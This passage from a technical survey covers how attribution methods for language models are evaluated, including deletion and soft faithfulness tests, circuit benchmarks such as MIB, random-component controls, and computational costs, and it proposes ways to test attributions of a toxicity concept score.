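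This result requires that the input can vary over an interval, that the baseline has some weight outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the class of models is rich enough to contain many piecewise linear functions that agree near the text and differ further away. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the last condition, but linear models don't, and their attributions are reliable. The result covers only the worst case over all models in the class, so integrated gradients may still work well on a particular trained network. However, Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, both in theory for random polynomials and in experiments on eight tabular and image datasets.

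The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, which is the right tool for very small changes. It doesn't cover relevance propagation either, because relevance propagation's attributions depend on how the network computes a function as well as on the function itself. But its conservation property is the same kind of guarantee about a total, so it can't by itself show how S would respond to a change.

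Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing the question first and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. For the moderator's note, this can make integrated gradients redundant. If the baseline is the same note with "artist" in place of "idiot", only that word differs, so by completeness its attribution is exactly S(note) − S(artist note), which can be computed directly with two forward passes.

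### Deleting tokens and keeping them

The most common tests of faithfulness, like those that Jantsch and colleagues ran on LTP, delete the top-ranked tokens first or restore them first. Both tests use only the order of the attributions, so doubling the score of "idiot" changes nothing. They also produce texts with gaps, so the results mix the model's reaction to the gaps with its reaction to the missing content.

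The two tests can disagree about the same attributions. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) ran both on film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct and measured how often the predicted sentiment flipped. When they deleted the top tokens first, integrated gradients did slightly worse than a random order in both models, but it did clearly better in both when they restored the top tokens first.

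Soft versions of the tests are meant to avoid the holes and to use the sizes of the scores. They scale the scores to between 0 and 1, then keep each token's embedding with a probability equal to its scaled score and otherwise replace it with zeros. The sufficiency test measures how close the model's next-token probabilities stay to the original ones. The comprehensiveness test instead uses the scaled scores as the probabilities of removing tokens, and a larger change in the next-token probabilities is better.

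Huang and Chan found a flaw in this design. A method that gives every token a high score keeps more of the text, which helps it in the sufficiency test whether or not the scores are any good. With Llama on film reviews, uniformly random scores kept 80 words on average and got a sufficiency of 0.132, while integrated gradients kept 18 words and got 0.089.

Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that all methods keep the same share of tokens. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 keep half of the tokens on average. Squaring them gives 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, which keeps 36%. They repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and take the area under the curve.

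With this control, random scores fell to last place in sufficiency, and the differences between most of the real methods became small. In one model, random scores averaged 0.427, and the real methods were all between 0.487 and 0.505 except ReAGent, which replaces words using another language model. In the other, random scores averaged 0.365, and the same methods were between 0.454 and 0.467. On one sentiment dataset, most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the tokens.

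Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, combines gradients with query–key similarities and had the best average comprehensiveness in both models. This result calls for caution because they chose the number of layers it uses separately for each model and dataset, picking whichever gave the best results on these same tests. Also, in one of the models, a single dataset of yes/no questions decided the ranking. The scores there went above 2 because removing part of the text changed the prediction more than blanking all of it. Over the other four datasets, Grad-ELLM averages 0.550, below raw attention weights (0.567) and zeroing one token at a time (0.568).

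Huang and Chan also ran the tests with the attention weights fixed at their values from the original text, as in frozen attention. This version measures what the tokens contributed given where the heads attended, while the ordinary version also lets the heads attend elsewhere. With the weights fixed, gradient × input had higher sufficiency than raw attention weights in both models. Someone who traces a concept with frozen attention could reasonably run both versions, since a large gap between them means that attention patterns affect the result.

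Uncontrolled soft tests are part of the case for Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA), which Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, designed for explaining the probability of a generated token. It gives token i the score

Mᵢ (β Hᵢ + γ Kᵢ)

where Mᵢ is the token's share of the attention flow that ends at the target, Hᵢ estimates the curvature of the target with respect to the token's embedding, and Kᵢ measures how much the next-token probabilities change when the token is masked. The curvature term is there to catch tokens whose gradient has vanished.

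HETA scored 10.3 in soft comprehensiveness with GPT-J on a dataset of long-range word associations, and the next-best method scored 2.05. These scores are hard to interpret, partly because Pramanik and colleagues didn't control how many tokens each method kept. Soft sufficiency as Huang and Chan define it ranges from 0 to 1, but HETA's results table includes values of −0.22 and 2.60, so the table must use another scale. Pramanik and colleagues also introduce a measure that subtracts the attribution on an irrelevant passage from the attribution on the relevant one. They say that each text's attributions add up to 1, which would make 1 the highest possible value, but they report 5.10 for HETA.

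In a separate, more relevant check, Pramanik and colleagues used patching to replace the contributions of the top-ranked tokens with values from another run, then measured the drop in the target's log-probability. HETA's ranking matched the measured drops better than attention rollout or gradients did, and removing its attention-flow term made the match worse. However, part of HETA's score comes from masking tokens and measuring the effect, which gives it an advantage in any test of this kind.

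Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, used deletion on real mistakes. They collected failures of small Qwen models on instruction following, mathematics, programming and agent tasks, and traced the difference in logit between the first wrong token and a token that would have put the answer right. For 60 failures, they masked the top-ranked tokens until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice:

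| Method | Average tokens masked | Failures that changed |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| Relevance propagation with frozen attention | 2.0 | 100% |
| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

In one failure, a user asked for a travel plan in a Shakespearean style without commas, but the model wrote a comma. Both versions of relevance propagation highlighted "not allowed" and "commas", while the gradient highlighted "Japan" and "Shakespearean".

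This is good evidence for relevance propagation over the plain gradient, and weak evidence for AttnLRP over the simpler version. The comparison doesn't include a random ranking as a baseline, so it doesn't show how easily these predictions flip anyway. The test also counts any change in the predicted token as a success, even if the new token is just as wrong. The failures tested came from the 17% to 41% of cases where Tan and colleagues could find a token that repaired the answer, so they may be unusually easy to trace.

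### Better ways to take a word out

Deleting a word, zeroing its embedding and swapping in another word are different interventions, and each can give a different drop in S. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, average over everything the word could have been. They compare the probability of a response given the full prompt with its probability when one token is unknown. The unknown token's possible values get weights from the model itself, by Bayes' rule. A candidate's weight is proportional to

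P(candidate | text before) × P(text after | text before and candidate)

The same weights work for a concept score. Suppose the only plausible words after "You are an" are "idiot" (weight 0.2, concept score 102), "artist" (0.5, 90) and "amateur" (0.3, 98). The weighted average score is 94.8, so "idiot" raised the score by 7.2 relative to that average. Replacing "idiot" with "artist" would have given a difference of 12.

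This avoids the holes, but it measures only what the word adds beyond what the context already implies. In a note about harassment, the model may give an insult a high probability in that place. The higher the probability, the closer the average comes to the actual score, and the less credit the word gets. Computing the average exactly also takes a forward pass for every word in the vocabulary, so in practice one would sample words instead.

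No removal test works well for the special token that begins every text. Models often direct a lot of attention to this token, which can raise its attribution. Arras and colleagues found that on Llama, ALTI-Logit gave it high importance along with the words that mattered. The model was probably never trained on text without this token, so deleting it is a poor way to check its importance. It is better to report its attribution separately.

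### Tests with a known answer

In some sentences, grammar determines in advance which word a prediction should depend on. For example, in "The keys to the cabinet are", the plural verb should depend on "keys". Arras and colleagues built a benchmark of 29,000 such examples from natural text and traced the difference in logit between the singular and plural verb forms. The table shows how often the subject was among the two tokens with the highest attributions for the smaller model in each of the three families.

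| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | not run | 86.7% | 69.0% |
| Relevance propagation with frozen attention | 68.8% | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| AttnLRP | 77.5% | 70.5% | 88.4% |
| Size of the gradient | 77.5% | 59.2% | 28.3% |
| Gradient × input | 29.2% | 26.2% | 36.5% |
| Random | 8.0% | 27.7% | 24.1% |

The best method depends on the model family, and the larger models showed much the same pattern. Arras and colleagues have no explanation for the difference between families, since the three architectures are similar in most respects. A method's good results on other models are therefore a reason to try it on a new model, but they don't show that it will work well there.

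The marked answer in this test is what a linguist would use. If the model relies on another clue in the sentence, a faithful attribution will look wrong. The marks can also be wrong, as in an earlier benchmark that marked the first subject in the sentence even when it belonged to another verb. After Arras and colleagues corrected this, ALTI-Logit's score on a related measure in GPT-2 small rose from about 0.60 to 0.81.

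The results also depend on the choice of measure. One measure required positive attributions on the verb's subject and zero or negative ones on every other word, and most methods did worse on it than random numbers. That requirement was unreasonable, because several words can push the prediction of a verb in the same direction.

A stricter approach is to train a model to contain a known circuit and check whether a method recovers it. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) includes such a test, InterpBench. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, list its results alongside those for ordinary language models. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients scored 0.81 when it blended activations and 0.71 when it blended embeddings, compared with 0.73 without integrated gradients and 0.44 for random edges. However, a model trained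 to contain a neat circuit may be easier to trace than one that learned its own.

### Keeping only a circuit

Most of MIB's tests use ordinary models, where nobody knows the true circuit. As in Hanna and colleagues' experiments, the test keeps a set C of the highest-ranked connections and gives the rest their values from a matched prompt. If m is the metric, the faithfulness of C is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

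where N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every connection replaced. Suppose the metric is a toxicity score, the note scores 102 and its "artist" version 90. A circuit that reproduces 99 has a faithfulness of 9/12 = 0.75.

The benchmark computes f for nine circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model. It summarises the curve by the area under it, which is larger for circuits that make the model do the task well, and by the area between the curve and 1, which is smaller for circuits that behave like the full model. These measures can conflict because f rises above 1 when a circuit leaves out components that reduce task performance. The distance from 1 is better for explaining a concept score, since anything that lowered the score is part of the explanation.

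In real models, the distance from 1 is about 0.7 for random edges and often below 0.1 for good methods. On indirect object identification in Qwen-2.5, the distance was 0.15 with plain attribution patching and 0.02 with integrated gradients. On hard science questions in Llama-3.1-8B, integrated gradients increased the distance from 0.18 to 0.22 when blending embeddings and to 0.37 when blending activations.

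A method's score depends partly on how closely the method resembles the test. In GPT-2 small, attribution patching had a distance of 0.03 when it used matched prompts, as the test does, and 0.29 when it estimated the effect of replacing activations with their averages.

Three teams entered methods for finding circuits in the 2025 shared task. Mondorf and colleagues averaged the scores of several existing methods. In GPT-2 small, their best combination reached an area under the curve of 2.43 on indirect object identification, against 1.85 for integrated gradients and 2.30 for patching every edge. Other methods can score higher than patching because patching changes one edge at a time, while the test replaces thousands together. As with the min(a + b, 1) detector, if either of two edges is enough on its own, both appear unimportant when patched separately.

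Nikankin and colleagues recomputed the edge scores on many resamples of the prompts and discarded edges whose scores kept changing sign. This gave distances of 0.01 to 0.08 on most tasks but 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama, where plain attribution patching had 0.09. Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from the embeddings to the output. Their method matched the best method in GPT-2 small, with a distance of 0.02, but its distance on the same task in Qwen-2.5 was 0.57.

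MIB's other track is more relevant to concept directions. It tests whether a method can find where a model stores a given variable, by changing that variable and checking that the output changes accordingly. *MIB* reports that methods trained with labels did best, and that sparse autoencoder features were no better than the ordinary dimensions of the activation. These results support starting a trace from a labelled direction, but the track doesn't test whether that direction can be traced back to the input.

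### Comparison with random components

Removing a large part of any network damages it, so a drop in performance means little without a control. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits with random sets of components of the same size and mix of attention heads and MLP blocks. The ablations of toxicity features in *Concept-Targeted Attribution* lacked this control.

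One study found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on six tasks in five models, taking the top 10% of components each time. The components that appeared in at least half of a task's circuits formed that task's shared set. With integrated gradients, the shared set covered a median of 88.6% of each prompt's circuit. On every task except Boolean logic, removing the shared set did more damage than removing random components.

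But the shared sets weren't specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own set lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's set did. Most of the overlap was in MLP blocks, which the model may need for every task. In the two Gemma models, MLP blocks made up over 90% of the components in these circuits.

With individual MLP neurons the pattern reversed. Removing a task's neurons hurt that task far more than the others, but the shared set covered a median of only 3.9% of each prompt's circuit. An explanation based on neurons may therefore be right for one moderator's note but barely apply to the next. One based on whole blocks will probably apply to both notes, but it may apply equally well to unrelated text, such as a recipe.

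The results also depended heavily on the choice of method. Integrated gradients and RelP both estimate the effects of patching, yet their scores for components on the same prompt had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. If each had a rank correlation of 0.9 with exact patching, their correlation with each other would be at least 0.62, so at least one of them must often be inaccurate. Noise among components that hardly matter can't explain all of the disagreement, because the top components differed too. Of all components in either method's circuit for a task, only 23% were in both circuits. By comparison, the circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks shared 56% of their components.

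### What the methods cost

The table shows the computation needed to explain one concept score on one text. Here n is the number of tokens, L is the number of layers, C is the number of components tested and m is the number of steps.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Memory | Cost grows with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting each token | n + 1 | 0 | One ordinary run | Number of tokens |
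| Gradient × input | 1 | 1 | Activations of every layer | Number of targets |
| LRP, AttnLRP, LTP | 1 | 1 | Activations of every layer | Number of targets |
| Integrated gradients | m | m | As for one gradient | Number of steps |
| Activation patching | C + 2 | 0 | Stored activations of the other run | Number of components |
| Attribution patching, RelP | 2 | 1 | Activations of two runs | Number of prompt pairs |
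| AtP\* | 2, plus less than 2 more for the softmax | About L/2 to L | Activations of two runs | Number of layers |
| Hessian correction | Up to m per component | About 2m per component | Somewhat more than a gradient | Steps and components |
| Edge attribution with integrated gradients | About m + 2 | m | Activations of two runs and a score for every edge | Steps, and edges to store |
| Path patching | 1 partial pass per route | 0 | Stored activations of two runs | Number of routes, which doubles with each block |
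| Attention rollout | 1 | 0 | An n × n table per layer | Square of text length |
| Information flow routes | 1 | 0 | Activations and attention weights | Number of edges kept |
| ALTI-Logit | 2 | 0 | An n × n table per layer | Square of text length |
| DecompX, DePass | 1, carrying up to n parts | 0 | Up to n times the ordinary activations | Number of parts |
| Attribution graph | 1 | 1 per node | Transcoders for every layer and a table of edges | Number of active features |
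| One sparse autoencoder, then LRP | 1 | 1 per feature traced | One autoencoder and a gradient | Number of features traced |
| CAGE | As for its base method, for each generated token | As for its base method, for each generated token | A table of all tokens | Length of the generated text |
| VTRACE | About 4 | 0 | An n × n table | Square of text length |
| HETA | n + 1 | About 2 per token and sample | More than a gradient | Tokens and samples |

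The number of passes is only a rough measure of computation. A backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass and needs the activations of every layer in memory. Multiple passes can also run together in one batch. Training transcoders takes far more computation than any single trace, but only has to be done once per model.

Huang and Chan timed several methods on film reviews in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Gradient × input took 0.63 seconds per review, integrated gradients with 16 steps took 6.45, ReAGent took 17.5, and zeroing one token at a time took 45.2. These times are for next-token predictions, so a trace from a probe halfway up the network would take about half as long.

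The published times for HETA seem too short for the method as described. Pramanik and colleagues report 455 seconds for 1,000 texts of 512 tokens in GPT-J, or less than half a second per text. Masking every token in turn would take 512 forward passes through a model of 6 billion parameters. Even at the full speed of the A100 GPU they used, that would take roughly ten seconds per text, or five if the passes reuse the computation for the tokens before the masked one. The reported time may leave out the masking, or the implementation may use a shortcut.

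For graphs that show how relevance moves between positions, Tan and colleagues reduced the computing time by putting several targets into one batch. Each copy of the text carries the relevance of a different position, so a single backward pass gives the edges into all of those positions. On 252 tokens in the smallest Qwen3 model, a batch of 16 reduced the time from 1.26 to 0.09 seconds. On 1,508 tokens, a batch of 8 reduced it from 6.23 to 2.67 seconds, but a batch of 16 reduced it only to 3.45. Memory use grew in proportion to the batch size.

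Which methods take little compute depends on the length of the text. Deleting each token of the 15-token note in turn takes 15 extra forward passes, which can run in one batch. Integrated gradients with 20 steps takes about four times as much arithmetic. In a 3,000-token document, deletion needs 3,000 extra passes, so it makes more sense to run relevance propagation once and then delete only the 20 or 30 highest-ranked tokens.

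### Testing a concept trace

Nearly all of these tests evaluate explanations of the model's output (a logit difference, a log-probability or next-token probabilities). The few published exceptions are partial. Palit and colleagues measured the concept score, but after removing features rather than input words. Hong and colleagues masked input words but measured answer accuracy. Goldberg and colleagues compared concept attributions with human annotations, which tests agreement with people more than faithfulness to the model. Nadaf's tests on reward models concerned blocks.

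The tests are easy to adapt. The deletion test keeps the probe at the same layer and position, and replaces words instead of removing them so that the position doesn't shift. Suppose the note scores 102, and replacing its three top-ranked words in turn lowers the score to 93, 91 and 90. These three scores average 91.3. If another method ranks the same words in a different order and gets 101, 92 and 90, its average is 94.3, so the first ranking is better. The restoring test starts with all three words replaced and puts the original words back in ranked order.

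In a soft test, the change in S replaces the change in next-token probabilities. All methods should still keep the same share of tokens. The result should also be in points of S, because dividing by the change from a blank text can produce inflated scores like those Huang and Chan got on yes/no questions.

One can compare a trace with patching by patching a sample of components, some with large attributions and some with small, and stopping each run at the probe. The correlation between the attributions and the measured effects shows whether the order is right, and the average error in points shows whether the sizes are right. The sizes should match if the attributions estimate the effect of a swap with the "artist" note, but they needn't if the attributions divide up the whole score, as the product of g and u shows.

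A known answer to test a method against is harder to get for a concept. One could write pairs of notes that differ in a single word, keep the pairs where the score changes a lot, and check whether the method ranks that word highest. This test leaves out insults that depend on a whole phrase. A small network with hand-written weights would cover those, but it would be less like a real model.

A trace should also be checked with other contrast tokens. Tan and colleagues repeated 12 of their traces with three other contrast tokens each, and on average 7.5 of the ten most important input tokens stayed the same. For the note, one could try "artist", "expert" and "angel" as contrasts. A word that ranks near the top with only one of them probably reflects that comparison more than the insult.

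Random controls matter most for a concept score, because any vector gives a score to trace. The simplest is to repeat the trace with a random vector of the same length. If "idiot" also ranks first for the random vector, it may rank first for toxicity only because the word strongly affects everything at the probe's position. A probe trained on shuffled labels is a stricter control, because its direction lies where the activations vary. Following Li and Subramani, one can also remove the components ranked highest for toxicity and measure the sentiment and truthfulness scores. If these change as much as the toxicity score, relative to how much each normally varies, the removed components are general rather than specific to toxicity.
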